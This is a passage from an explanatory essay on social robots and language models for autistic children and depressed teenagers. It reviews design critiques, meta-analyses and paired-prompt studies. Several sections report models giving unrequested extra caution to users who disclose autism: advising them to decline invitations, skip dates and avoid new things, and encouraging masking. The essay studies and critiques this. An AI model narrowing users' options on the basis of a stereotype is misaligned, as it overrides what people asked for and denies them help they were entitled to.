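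Jang and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a familiar conflict between what disabled people want and what professionals think is good for them. That explains only part of the disagreement. The counsellor may well have wanted more conformity than the participants did, but several of her objections were that GPT-4 gave advice for non-autistic people, which is close to what critics of biased models say.

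The participants had good reasons to be satisfied. Nine mentioned the clear layout of the answers, seven the speed and six the privacy, and some liked the polite tone. Five had felt they had nobody to ask about these problems, and one described her husband's advice as "pretty hurtful". Help is often scarce outside work too. *Reimagining Support* (2025), which surveyed 200 autistic adults about AI and negative self-talk, notes that therapy presents challenges for many of them. Courtesy and clarity are part of a good conversation, so these ratings should count as evidence of quality.

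The ratings are much weaker evidence about the quality of the advice. Someone who fills in a survey minutes after a chat doesn't yet know whether the advice will work. Participants also tend to give confident guesses higher ratings. The graduate student often asked follow-up questions before answering, which put off seven participants, whereas GPT-4 usually assumed the missing context and replied at once. Seven participants felt that GPT-4 understood them better. A mistaken assumption about autistic people could also seem like understanding if it was pleasant enough.

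Supporters can fairly object that this was one counsellor's opinion of a 2023 model, and that current models would probably give better advice. But the participants' enthusiasm dates from the same period and is based on a comparison with one graduate student.

### What an average benefit can hide

None of these trials compared autistic and non-autistic users of the same system, or teenagers with and without a mental illness. None measured stereotyping or used a scripted robot as the control.

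Two studies of related systems come closer to a control of that kind. *Pediatric social robotics in ASD* mentions that systems adapted with recordings of autistic children's interactions produced more coherent dialogue than scripted ones. But coherence is a property of the text, and a coherent reply can still be a cliché. *LLM-Storyteller* describes an experiment in which children became more creative after telling stories with a creative robot than with an uncreative one. The experiment used both a hidden operator and a language model, so it tested the effect of creative behaviour from either source.

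The lack of group comparisons matters because supporters compare language models with earlier robots, while critics compare how well the models serve different groups. In an invented example, a scripted robot's conversations score 4 out of 10 for autistic and non-autistic children alike, and a language model raises the score to 6 for autistic children and 9 for the others. Supporters would be right that autistic children are better off, but critics would also be right that a three-point gap has opened. A family choosing between the two robots would do better with the language model, but a school buying it for a mixed class should also know about the gap.

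Averages can mislead within a group as well. If eight autistic children each gain three points and two each lose five, the average gain is 1.4 and the trial looks like a modest success. With so few children, researchers would struggle to tell whether the two losses were chance or a sign that the robot fails some kinds of children, such as those who speak in single words. Trials often exclude people the robot might fail. Koegel and colleagues required participants to be able to hold a conversation, and Kian and colleagues turned away the most depressed students.

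Small trials are also poor at detecting rare harm. The 14 students with Blossom completed roughly 140 sessions. Even if none had contained a harmful reply, and the sessions were independent, the true rate could still plausibly be about one session in fifty. At that rate, a robot that talks with a depressed teenager every day would give a harmful reply about every seven weeks.

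## The view that the main fault lies in how the robots are designed

Suppose the designers of Leah's robot built it to teach her to make eye contact and stay on topic. When she brings up the axolotl person, the robot steers her back to the exercise. A language model with no bias about autism would probably do the same, because it would have the same instructions. On the third view, this case is typical, and autistic users get poor conversations mainly because researchers build robots to correct them, which a fairer model would not change.

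People who hold this view can also accept that models are biased. Naba Rizvi, a computer scientist who identifies as autistic, is one of its main proponents. In Disability Scoop's *Why Robots Are Not Effective Autism Support Tools*, she also argues that biased training data produce biased algorithms. This view differs from the first on which fault causes more harm.

### What researchers build the robots to do

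*Are Robots Ready to Deliver Autism Inclusion?* (2024), led by Rizvi, reviewed 142 HRI papers published between 2016 and 2022 that named autistic people as the robot's users. Her thesis, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), gives the methods and figures. The team screened up to 50 of the most relevant results from each venue, so the review is a large sample of the field but not a complete count.

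Three researchers coded each paper by the robot's purpose: treatment, diagnosis, support, help for specialists such as teachers, or raising awareness of autism. They also coded each paper by its model of autism. The medical model describes autism as a disorder to cure or reduce, while the social model describes it as a difference that becomes disabling when the surroundings don't accommodate it.

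| What the review found | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Applied the medical model | 93.5% |
| Aimed at diagnosis or treatment | 86% |
| Had no input from autistic people at the design stage | nearly 90% |
| Left out autistic people's perspectives at every stage | 17.7% |
| Included no autistic adults, among studies that gave ages | 86% |

The robot's role matters too. A mentor typically picks the topic, asks questions with right answers and judges the replies, which leaves a child little room to start a conversation. Most of the 76 studies with human-like robots cast the robot as a mentor, and another 15 studies used animal-like robots in that role. UC San Diego's *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong When it Comes to Autism* makes the stronger claim that all 76 studies used human-like robots to teach social skills.

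The 93.5% corresponds to 129 papers, which implies a total of 138. Out of all 142 papers it would be 91%, which hardly weakens the point. More importantly, the team counted any paper about therapy, skills training or diagnosis as applying the medical model, so the first two rows of the table largely measure the same thing. Rizvi also writes that 86% of the papers put the whole burden of overcoming miscommunication on autistic people. These are the same 122 papers that aimed at diagnosis or treatment, so this is an interpretation of that figure and not a further finding.

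The review shows that correction was the field's usual aim before ChatGPT-style models reached robots. But the team coded papers and did not rate interactions, so the review is not evidence that the conversations were poor. A robot that teaches turn-taking could still be better company than one built for companionship.

### Lessons that few autistic people asked for

In *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots*, Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues (2024) assessed 12 reviews of autism robots published since 2020, along with one that autistic people had helped to produce. They judged that only the co-produced review seriously considered what autistic people want from research. Three reviews used inclusive language, and the others described autism in terms of deficits. Several claimed more for the robots than the trials supported. This is a short workshop paper with no formal coding scheme, so its verdicts are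 informed opinions more than measurements.

Their best evidence about what autistic people want is a survey from Scotland, in which autistic people ranked 25 research topics. Mental health and well-being came first, and treatments and interventions, a category that includes social skills training, came 24th. We can't infer from this ranking whether a particular child dislikes her robot's lessons, and people who can fill in such a survey may want different things from children who barely speak. But the survey is evidence against the assumption that autistic people are eager for a robot that teaches social skills.

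Hundt and colleagues also argue that a successful lesson can do harm. Many autistic people hide their traits to pass as non-autistic, and research links this masking to poorer mental health. Eye contact can be uncomfortable or even painful for them, yet these robots are most often used to train it. If Leah learns to look the robot in the eye despite the discomfort, the trial records an improvement. The reviews that promote such training generally don't discuss or measure the possible harm.

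The paper makes this point through satire, by imagining a robot for "neurotypical spectrum disorder", whose symptoms include a repetitive need for small talk about the weather. The robot is cancelled because the risk of harm to its users is too high, and the paper suggests that makers of autism robots consider cancelling theirs too. The satire is fair, since a list of deficits depends heavily on who writes it.

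Neither Rizvi nor Hundt and colleagues studied robots for teenagers with mental illness, and their criticism applies only partly to those robots. EMAR's designers worked with hundreds of teenagers from the start. A depressed teenager may also want to change how she feels, whereas an autistic child may not want to become less autistic.

### Misunderstanding that runs both ways

Much of this criticism draws on the "double empathy problem", a theory that the autism scholar Damian Milton proposed in 2012. Milton argued that people with very different ways of experiencing the world struggle to understand each other, so when a conversation between an autistic and a non-autistic person fails, both contribute to the failure. In the older account, autistic people lack the skills needed to understand others.

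The two accounts predict different outcomes when two autistic people talk. If autistic people simply lacked social skill, such pairs should do worst. Hundt and colleagues cite studies that compared autistic, non-autistic and mixed groups and found that communication usually worked well within each group and broke down more often between them. Another study they cite found that after only a brief impression, non-autistic people were less willing to interact with autistic people, a reluctance that can't be a deficit in the autistic person's understanding.

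On this account, a robot that trains only the autistic child addresses only half the problem. If Leah calls someone an axolotl person, a mentor robot that doesn't understand the phrase will probably treat it as her mistake. Rizvi suggests building robots that teach non-autistic people how autistic people communicate, which researchers have hardly tried.

It's less clear how the theory applies to conversations with a robot, since the research is about interactions between two people. In *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*, Dubois-Sage, Jacquet and colleagues (2024) consider whether autistic people find robots easier to understand because robots' sparse expressions make them resemble autistic speakers. They reject the comparison and prefer simpler explanations, such as that robots are predictable and give off fewer social signals at once.

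The theory also does not clearly favour this view over the first. A language model that has learned mostly from non-autistic writers might misread Leah much as a non-autistic stranger would, even in a robot with no list of behaviours to correct. In that case, the two-way misunderstanding would come partly from the model.

### Do autistic people want robots that look less human?

Critics often add that the robots have the wrong bodies. Rizvi cites earlier work in which autistic children preferred robots that don't look human, and notes that only 13.9% of the studies in the review used such robots. Designers who want a child to use her new skills with people have a reason to choose a human-like robot, so the therapeutic aim could conflict with the child's preference.

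Some evidence supports this view. Dubois-Sage and colleagues describe an experiment with a robotic doll and a human mime who made the same gestures. Each appeared either with a human face and clothes or with a mask and a metallic grey suit. Autistic children interacted more with the mechanical-looking version, even when it was the human mime. In *How the Realism of Robot Is Needed for Individuals With Autism Spectrum*, 23 autistic people aged 17 to 25 had interviews with a person and with an android, a robot made to closely resemble a human. They were keener to practise with the android than with the person, and the less human the android seemed to them, the keener they were.

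Other results suggest that some autistic young people prefer more human-like robots. When 16 autistic adolescents met three robots, eight preferred one that looked like a plush toy, four a mechanical one and four an android. Those with the most pronounced autistic traits tended to choose the android. In another study that Dubois-Sage and colleagues review, half of the autistic children put Kaspar, the most human-like of six robots, among their three favourites, although it was among the least popular with non-autistic children.

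A newer study also poses a problem for the critics. Benedicto Rodríguez, Zorrilla-Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Gender and diagnostic differences in children’s preferences for social robot design*, asked 21 autistic and 22 non-autistic children to choose among six robots in an online questionnaire. The autistic children clearly preferred the humanoid Pepper. Only three of the autistic children were girls, and choosing a robot in a questionnaire is different from spending time with it. Still, the claim that autistic people in general prefer less humanlike robots looks too strong. Many do and many don't, so a designer would have to ask the intended users.

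Another result from the same questionnaire gives more support to the third view. Autistic children mostly wanted a robot for play and socialising, which is quite different from wanting it to correct how they socialise. Non-autistic children more often wanted help with homework or sport.

### The reply from researchers who build therapeutic robots

Researchers who build therapeutic robots can reply that families ask for help with specific skills, and that not teaching a child those skills can harm her too. Benedicto Rodríguez and colleagues also interviewed six professionals and five relatives of autistic people. One professional wanted robots to teach street safety, and described a family whose teenage daughter couldn't manage any daily activity alone. The objection to masking doesn't apply to street safety, because crossing a road safely doesn't require anyone to look less autistic.

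Critics concede part of this. Rizvi notes that autistic adults have expressed interest in developing social skills, and recommends that researchers support them. So the dispute is partly about who chooses which skills to develop. A parent's request is evidence of need, but it can't replace the child's view.

The builders can also cite results. Ramnauth and colleagues write that robots can elicit engagement and new social behaviour, though they are cautious about lasting benefits. Dubois-Sage and colleagues review 50 experiments. In one, with 14 children, those who trained with NAO got better at recognising emotions, while those who trained with a person did not. In another, with 44 children, three months of sessions with NAO and a therapist worked about as well as sessions with the therapist alone. The second result is useful if the robot saves labour or keeps a reluctant child interested,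 but it doesn't show that the robot taught anything extra.

The largest recent synthesis, *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children’s Social and Emotional Development* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), pooled 66 studies with 3,468 participants and found an average gain of 0.32 standard deviations in social and emotional skills (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.49). For children with special needs who used robots without generative AI, the gain was 0.36 (0.13 to 0.59). If scores follow a bell curve, the second gain would put the average child in the robot group ahead of about 64% of the comparison group. That is a modest benefit, and probably worth having if the child can use the skill.

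This figure covers more than autism, because "special needs" here includes reading difficulties and diabetes. The results varied widely between studies, and 27 of the 66 had a high risk of bias in how they assigned children to groups. When *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* pooled only randomised trials, the five with autistic children gave the uncertain average described earlier. The likely range for the true effect in a new setting was even wider, from −1.66 to 2.56, so a clinic buying a robot can't count on a benefit.

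Zhang and colleagues also tested which features of the robots and children were associated with larger gains. Only the robot's role made a statistically significant difference.

| Robot's role | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (structured lessons) | 0.00 | −0.21 to 0.21 |
| Tutor (individual, adaptive feedback) | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.64 |
| Companion or peer | 0.32 | −0.02 to 0.65 |
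| Companion or peer, children with special needs only | 0.45 | 0.18 to 0.73 |
| Tutor, children with special needs only | 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.66 |

This is some of the best quantitative evidence that a robot's purpose matters, although the study is favourable to robots. It is plausible that fixed lessons are the problem and that a robot has to respond to the individual child. The evidence doesn't show that teaching itself is the problem, because tutors also teach and did reasonably well on average. For children with special needs, companions had a larger average effect than tutors, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance.

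Critics also object to what these outcomes measure, however large the effect. Most measure how the child changed, and if the change is more eye contact, the two sides will disagree about whether it is a gain. A positive average also doesn't show whether the children enjoyed the conversations or whether the robot understood them. In one trial that Zhang and colleagues describe, autistic children at first engaged well with a therapy robot, but took part less and showed more negative behaviour as the sessions went on. They may have resented the exercises or just become bored with the robot.

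### Would a different model help?

The first and third views imply different results if a designer replaces only the model. Here are four invented replies to Leah's question about a present for an axolotl person.

| | Model with clichés about autism | Model without them |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with instructions to correct her conversation | Warns her that parties are loud, then drills eye contact | Drills eye contact |
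| Robot with instructions to help with what she asks | Warns her that parties are loud | Suggests an axolotl book and asks about her budget |

On the first view, most of the improvement comes from moving right across the table, to a better model, while on the third it comes from moving down, to a better design. In this example, Leah gets a useful answer only if both change. The third view is right that a better model can't help if the robot is designed to ignore her question. But the stronger form of that view, on which the model hardly matters, is wrong, because the robot in the bottom left cell has a well-meant design and still gives her a cliché.

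Existing trials don't provide the results needed to fill in this table. Zhang and colleagues found a larger average effect for robots with generative AI than for conventional ones (0.47 versus 0.31), but the difference could easily be due to chance, and only 13 of their 166 effect sizes came from the newer robots. Comparing robots with and without generative AI also doesn't show the effect of replacing a biased model with a fairer one.

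The two faults can also make each other worse, because the designer's aims reach the model through the prompt. A team that wants to reduce a deficit will tend to describe the user by that deficit, as in the earlier example of a prompt that turned Leah's question into a lesson. The model will then probably draw on clinical writing that uses such descriptions. A model that answers Leah well elsewhere could give her a stereotyped reply here because the instructions introduced the bias.

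There is some evidence that small models don't recognise the problem with such a description, though a model might resist it. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to decide whether sentences were ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people, in this case autistic people. The models did not flag sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness, even after seeing 58 examples in which people had labelled such language anti-autistic. Yet they often flagged "aspie" and "autie", words that some autistic people use for themselves. A robot with a similar model might accept the designer's "deficit" but object when a teenager calls himself an aspie. Larger and newer models may well do better, and a model may behave differently in conversation than when classifying sentences.

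The designers' influence could continue after the first prompt. If therapists rate transcripts by how well the child stayed on task, and designers use the best-rated ones as examples for the next version, the robot will get better at redirecting children. None of these studies traced this happening, but it could happen without ill will. This influence also makes blame hard to assign, since a stereotyped reply could come from the model or the designer, and a reader who can't see the prompt has little way to tell which.

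## How models answer users who say they are autistic

A paired-prompt test gives a model the same instructions and question with and without the words "I'm autistic", which can separate the model's influence from the designer's. If the advice differs, the difference comes from the model. Recent tests leave little doubt that this happens. It is less clear whether the new advice is worse, since people who disclose a diagnosis usually hope it will change the answer.

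*Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"* notes that disclosing a disability to colleagues can lead to discrimination, so many neurodivergent people who can hide their disability disclose it mainly in safe online communities or to chatbots. If a chatbot then gives them worse advice, disclosing their disability has harmed them in one of the few places where it felt safe.

### Why a negative score doesn't mean a bad reply

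There is still little research on how models answer users who say they are autistic. *Examining large language models within autism-related contexts*, a review of 34 papers, calls work on models' bias against autistic people particularly limited. Much of the early work measured associations between words rather than answers to users.

The best-known result comes from Brandsen and colleagues' *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models* (2024), described earlier. Sentences such as "I have autism" had stronger negative associations than "I am a bank robber". According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, most of the study's 11 encoders were small programs for comparing sentences, and the others were GPT-2 and an OpenAI model.

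The bank robber comparison is little help in predicting how a chatbot would reply to someone who says they are autistic. Encoders give similar numbers to texts with similar uses, so the score reflects which texts a sentence resembles. "My grandmother died yesterday" would presumably score badly too, but a decent chatbot would answer it kindly. "I have autism" also has the form people use to announce illnesses, so part of its score may come from its resemblance to medical talk. If Leah says "I have autism" before asking about the axolotl person, the sentence gets the same score whether the robot then suggests a book or tells her to stay home.

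To find out what such associations do to users, researchers have to ask a chat model for help and read what it writes.

### The same dilemma with and without a diagnosis

*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large test of this kind. The researchers took 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier research: that they have poor social skills, or are introverted, difficult, dangerous, either unusually clever or unintelligent, weird, obsessive, uninterested in romance, unemotional, creative, honest or mean. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. In the one about introversion, the user feels drained after a long day and asks whether to join coworkers for drinks or decline.

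Six models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3) each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which gave 120 per stereotype. Each model then chose between the two options in every variation, ten times under each of four conditions: the user disclosed nothing, said they were autistic, claimed the stereotyped trait (for example, "introverted") or claimed its opposite ("extroverted"). In total, the models produced about 345,000 answers.

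The two trait conditions make this design more informative than a simple paired-prompt test. They show whether the trait affects a model's answers to a dilemma at all, which it did in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. They also allow a comparison between a model's answers to a user who says they are autistic and its answers to one who only says they are introverted.

Disclosing autism changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations. Most of the large changes involved four stereotypes. The table adds up the published counts for all six models.

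| The user's dilemma | Advice counted | Nothing disclosed | User says they are autistic | User claims the stereotyped trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a social event while tired | Decline | 35% | 74% | 55% (introverted) |
| Choose a favourite or try something new | Choose the favourite | 42% | 82% | 69% (obsessive) |
| Go on a date | Don't go | 34% | 46% | 54% (unromantic) |
| Confront someone | Let it go | 36% | 43% | 44% (dangerous) |

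Every model advised users to decline social invitations much more often when they said they were autistic. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the most, from 16% without the disclosure to 74% with it. With the disclosure, Llama 4 Scout had the highest rate, 84%, up from 40%, and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest, 61%, up from 34%. In the dating dilemmas, Llama 4 Scout advised 69% of users who said they were autistic not to go, compared with 49% of users who disclosed nothing.

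Wohn and colleagues report Claude's change on invitations as a gap of 0.79, which is the difference between the two rates divided by the larger rate. Readers could mistake this for 79 percentage points, but the rise was 59 points, which is still a very large effect for a three-word self-description.

Surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that users who said "I am autistic" got more advice to avoid social events than users who said "I am introverted" or used a similar word such as "shy" or "antisocial". The models therefore did more than treat "autistic" as meaning "introverted". They may also have drawn on text about sensory overload and exhaustion, which would be a better reason for caution than a supposed dislike of company.

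The models' extra caution about confrontation when advising autistic users is not good evidence that they treat autistic people as dangerous, though the paper counts it as a sign of this. The models told users who called themselves dangerous to let the matter go about as often as they told users who called themselves calm (44% and 45%). The extra caution looks more like a general tendency to steer autistic users away from anything stressful.

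A check within the study supports this. If the diagnosis affected answers by calling up a stereotype, its effect should be largest in the dilemmas where the trait itself had the largest effect. On average, the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model), though the correlation was stronger for some combinations, such as Gemini's advice about favourites (0.60). Wohn and colleagues suggest that the models' answers may partly reflect assumptions about what autistic users want to hear.

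Some advice became less cautious. GPT-4o mini told autistic users more often to push for an unconventional idea in a group project (82% versus 70%) and to demand that a coworker stop an annoying habit (80% versus 71%). Disclosure made little difference in the dilemmas about intelligence, honesty and meanness. These results make it unlikely that the word "autistic" simply makes the models' answers more negative about the user.

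These percentages may not carry over to real conversations. The prompt introduced the diagnosis with the words "I have the following attribute", an unnatural phrase that draws attention to the label. The models also had to pick one of two options, so they could not suggest a compromise such as going for half an hour. A model that picked "decline" 74% of the time might rarely give a flat no in free conversation. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Each model's 1,200 answers per condition came from only 120 dilemmas, so the smaller changes are less certain than the significance tests suggest, though the changes on invitations and favourites are too large for this to matter.

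### What autistic adults thought of the advice

The team interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65, because percentages can't show whether the change was unwelcome. The lead author, who is autistic, ran the interviews. Participants saw charts of how disclosure had changed the models' choices, along with the reasons a model gave. They then compared full written answers to the same question with and without a disclosure.

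Participants disagreed sharply about the models' cautious advice. When a model discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, one participant was furious and thought such advice could do real damage, while another said that it "kind of makes sense". One welcomed the caution because she did not want a chatbot to push her into something that led to burnout. Another complained that the advice was "keeping you safe" but "not helping you be you". Some approved of the caution in one situation and found it patronising in another.

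The paper's title comes from a participant who felt that a cold, clinical reply treated the autistic user like the emotionless alien in *Star Trek*. He and the participant who was furious about the dating advice were the only two of the 11 who never used language models. Regular users may have learned to tolerate this kind of advice, or people who dislike it may avoid the models. Eleven interviews are too few to tell, but surveys of current users could miss the people who object most.

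Participants were more positive about the full written answers. Several liked that the versions for autistic users were more concrete and suggested specific things to do, and one called the ordinary answers "word vomit". This supports the argument that disclosure can improve a reply. But the researchers chose the few examples themselves, so it is unclear how typical the improvement is.

Some participants also viewed the model's choice more favorably after reading its reasons. One had expected condescension but found concern for the autistic person's comfort. These reasons are weak reassurance because the prompt asked for the decision before the reasons, so the model may have been politely justifying a choice it had already made. A robot that explains itself warmly could make unhelpful caution easier to accept.

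Despite their criticisms, most participants said they would still disclose their autism when asking for this kind of advice, and only one said they would not. One planned to tell ChatGPT straight after the interview. Several preferred to describe particular traits instead of using the label, which would give the model more information about them and reduce guesswork.

### What might explain the change

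One possible explanation is that models have learned false claims about autism. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and 178 people in Spain on 28 statements. Eighteen were myths, such as "autistic people have no empathy", and ten were facts, two of them repeated as a check. The paper reports an error rate of 44.8% for the models and 36.2% for the people, who were unusually well educated. Among the models, GPT-4 had the lowest error rate, at 41.6%, and Gemini the highest, at 48.7%.

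These figures deserve little weight. The paper's results for each statement imply that the people made errors about 24% of the time, not 36.2% as published. The published figure is closer to how often they agreed with any statement, true or false (about 37%), which would not measure error. The paper doesn't report the models' results for each statement, so readers can't recalculate the models' scores.

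Even a model that does well on a reliable quiz about autism may not act on what it knows. In this study, the models reportedly did better than people at rejecting the claim that all autistic people are the same. In the advice test, however, the label "autistic" shifted thousands of answers in the same direction. A robot could therefore pass a quiz on autism and still give every autistic child the same advice, such as to avoid parties.

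Another explanation is that models associate autism with needing help. Park and colleagues looked for this association by having GPT-4o mini play four college students, aged 20 and 21, who had an afternoon to agree on a topic and format for a group assignment. One of the four was autistic, and the others knew it. The team ran the simulation 120 times, and each character was autistic in a quarter of the runs. After each conversation, the model answered questions on behalf of the characters in it.

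When a character's partner was autistic, the model's answers included difficulties in 58% of cases, compared with 43% when neither was autistic. The question behind these figures did not mention autism, so this is the study's fairest comparison. Other questions asked directly about the effect of the partner's autism. The non-autistic characters said they had treated the autistic one differently 77% of the time. The autistic characters rated their treatment 9.2 out of 10 and hardly noticed any difference. They also reported difficulties because the other person was not autistic 76% of the time, while non-autistic characters reported difficulties because of the other person's autism only 35% of the time.

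In the model's account, autistic students struggle, considerate classmates make allowances, and the autistic students are grateful. This is friendlier than the old deficit view, and it includes non-autistic people adapting, as critics of autism robots want. But the classmates do most of the adapting, and the autistic students' success depends on other people's patience. A model that portrays autistic people this way could plausibly protect an autistic user more than they want, much as the models did in the advice test. The link is speculative, because the simulation covered one small model and none of its characters was a user asking for help. Leading questions also probably produced some of the larger differences.

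Models may also have too little information about how autistic people talk among themselves. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) gave ten small open models 2,120 sentences from Reddit discussions related to autism. They asked each model to rewrite every sentence twice, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a non-autistic person addressing other non-autistic people. Three models mostly failed at the task or could not do it, which left seven models and 13,274 usable pairs of rewrites.

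The autistic versions kept slightly fewer of the original words than the non-autistic versions, but the difference was only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both preserved the meaning equally well. Some models failed at the task. One reportedly returned the heading "Rewritten Sentence:" with nothing after it in the autistic voice, although it completed the non-autistic version. Another invented content to suit each audience. Others described the task instead of doing it, although an instruction to save the results in a spreadsheet may have caused some of these failures.

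The paper attributes these failures to safety training. That might be right, but the study compared different models rather than the same model before and after such training. Its numbers are also hard to reconcile in places. For the model that supposedly left the autistic version blank, the similarity between the two versions was 0.86, which is odd if one of them was empty.

A smaller part of the study is closer to Leah's problem. Two autistic adults explained how they understood 15 disputed sentences, and the researchers compared their explanations with the models'. One sentence was a question about whether "autism speak" used to be good. The two adults recognised a reference to the charity Autism Speaks, while one model interpreted it as the way autistic people talk. Fifteen sentences show little about how often this happens, but a model might misread an autistic user who doesn't mention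 a diagnosis in the same way.

The rewriting test asked models to speak as an autistic person rather than to one, so it matters most for robots that play an autistic character or put an autistic child's message into words. The paired prompts remain the most direct evidence of how models give ordinary advice.

### Accommodation or stereotyping?

A model that changes its advice when a user discloses autism may be accommodating the user or stereotyping them. Accommodation changes a reply to meet a need or preference that this user has, while stereotyping changes it to fit a belief about autistic people in general. Both can produce the same words. For example, "You could leave early" is thoughtful advice about a disco for a user who hates noise, but slightly insulting to one who loves discos.

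The dieting advice from the chatbot Tessa showed that a reply can also adapt too little to its user. Three questions can help to judge a change:

- Does it rest on something the person said, beyond the diagnosis?
- Did the person ask for this kind of change?
- Does it narrow the person's options?

Suppose Maya invites Leah to her birthday party, which will have a disco. Leah tells the robot, "I'm autistic. Maya's party is going to be really loud. Should I go?" Here are some invented examples of how it could reply.

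| Reply | Rests on more than the diagnosis? | Did she ask for it? | Narrows her options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Loud parties can be too much. It's fine to stay home." | No, she never said that noise bothers her | She asked whether to go, but not for extra caution | Yes |
| "You could take ear defenders in case you want them." | No | No | No |
| "Do you like loud music, or does it bother you?" | No, but it finds out | No | No |
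| After she says that loud music hurts: "Go for the games and leave before the disco." | Yes | Partly | A little, for a reason she gave |
| After she says she is worn out and wants help saying no: "Tell Maya you'd like to see her another day." | Yes | Yes | No, she has already decided |

The first reply is stereotyping, even though it sounds kind and would suit some autistic children well. Leah might be mentioning the noise because she is excited. The last reply also keeps her away from the party, but it helps her do something she has chosen. Counting how often a robot says "stay home" would make the two replies look equally bad.

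The ear defenders are a harder case. Leah hasn't said that noise bothers her, so the suggestion rests on a generalisation. But sensitivity to sound is common among autistic people, and a sensible adult who knew nothing else about Leah might mention it too. General knowledge about a group is often useful when information about the individual is missing. The problem is how heavily the robot relies on it. An unnecessary tip adds only a sentence to the conversation, but Leah could miss the party if the robot advises her to stay home when she doesn't need to.

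For this reason, the most important consideration should usually be whether a reply narrows the user's options. A robot can use a generalisation to decide what to ask or offer, but it needs better evidence before advising someone to give something up. The exception is when the user asks about the group. If Leah asks what other autistic children do at discos, a general answer is appropriate.

The answers to these questions differ across the dilemmas in Wohn and colleagues' test. In the dilemmas about invitations, the user has already said that they are tired, so a reply that tells them to rest responds to something they said. Supporters of the models could add that tiredness may matter more when the user is autistic, because pushing through it could lead to burnout, as one participant feared. That is a reasonable defence of some extra caution.

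That argument is a weaker defence of an increase from 35% to 74%. The user was equally tired in both versions, so the diagnosis alone produced the change. Nobody asked for extra caution, and following the advice would mean missing an evening with other people. An ordinary adviser would ask how tired the person was or suggest going briefly. The forced choice ruled out both responses, so the result is better evidence of a strong lean towards avoidance than of how a model would handle the whole conversation.

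The dilemmas about favourites look more like plain stereotyping. A typical user asks whether to suggest a film they have seen ten times or try something new that a friend suggested. Models recommend the favourite roughly twice as often when the user says they are autistic, even though the user never mentions finding new things difficult. One such answer matters little, but someone who gets it every time will try fewer new things.

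The change in dating advice is smaller but matters more. The users in these dilemmas say they are anxious, but people who aren't autistic also get anxious before dates. Research that Wohn and colleagues cite found that autistic people are about as interested in romance as others but have fewer opportunities. Aspect's *dating apps help autistic adults find connection* describes a survey of more than 100 autistic adults, in which 83% had met someone in person through a dating app and almost half had formed a long-term relationship. The respondents had chosen to use the apps, and many also reported emotional strain and safety problems. It is therefore sensible to advise caution about how to meet a stranger, but advice not to go at all could keep people from something they want.

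Advice about confrontation is the hardest to judge. Other people, including the police, sometimes misread autistic behaviour as threatening, so an autistic person may run a greater risk by challenging a stranger. A model can advise against confrontation because of that risk without assuming any weakness in the user. But the person who faces prejudice would still be the one giving way. A good reply would explain the risk and leave the decision to the user.

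Disclosing a diagnosis also seems to improve models' answers less than users might hope. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) analysed 576 language model answers to prompts that described neurodivergent users in different ways. Naming the user's profile barely reduced advice that encouraged masking. Only prompts with full instructions reduced it substantially, by 36% to 44%. The masking advice fits a complaint from the interviews that models sometimes urged autistic users to blend in while praising others for standing out. In the advice test, Claude 3.5 Haiku told 68% of users who said they were autistic not to share a personal story that might seem weird, compared with 52% of users who disclosed nothing.

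Wohn and colleagues conclude that the same reply may feel like bias to one user and personalisation to another. People's reactions do differ in this way, but we can still tell bias from personalisation. A reply that assumes things the user never said and advises them to give something up is stereotyped, even if the user likes it. The participants' disagreement is a good reason for a robot to ask before it adapts.

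### Evidence from adults, applied to children

None of these results comes from autistic children or teenagers. Wohn and colleagues interviewed adults, and many of the study's dilemmas involve coworkers, dates or university-style group work. Park and colleagues simulated students in their twenties and had no human participants. The myth quiz was open to people aged 16 and over, but its participants were members of the public with an average age of 37. The rewriting study included two autistic people, both adults. Brandsen and colleagues involved no real users, and neither did Höhn and colleagues, who tested disclosures in robot dialogues.

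The advice may well lean the same way for children, since much of the text about autistic children comes from adults who worry about them. The lean could even be stronger, because developers have good reasons to make models more careful with young users. But a model might encourage a ten-year-old to join in, since so much advice for parents is about helping children make friends. Researchers could test this without involving children by rerunning the paired prompts with birthday parties and school clubs.

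It would be harder to learn what the advice does to a child. The adults in the interviews could recognise a cliché, compare two answers and get angry. One of them suggested asking every question twice, with and without the diagnosis. A ten-year-old is unlikely to think of this, and she couldn't try it with a robot that already has her diagnosis in its prompt. But her parents and friends may tell her to go to the party anyway, and they probably matter more to most children than the robot does. Advice to stay home would do the most harm to a lonely child who talks mainly to the robot, because she has fewer people to counter it.

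## How models treat teenagers and people with mental illness

Suppose a sixteen-year-old named Ben tells the robot in his school library that he has depression and asks it to help him plan his history revision. The robot's language model may have learned stereotypes of teenagers as reckless or troubled, and of people with mental illness as fragile or dangerous. Either stereotype could lead the robot to talk about Ben's safety instead of his revision.

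Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes chatbots as an increasingly common source of emotional support for teenagers. But most researchers have studied beliefs about teenagers and stigma about mental illness separately, and the work on mental illness mostly concerns adults or people of unknown age.

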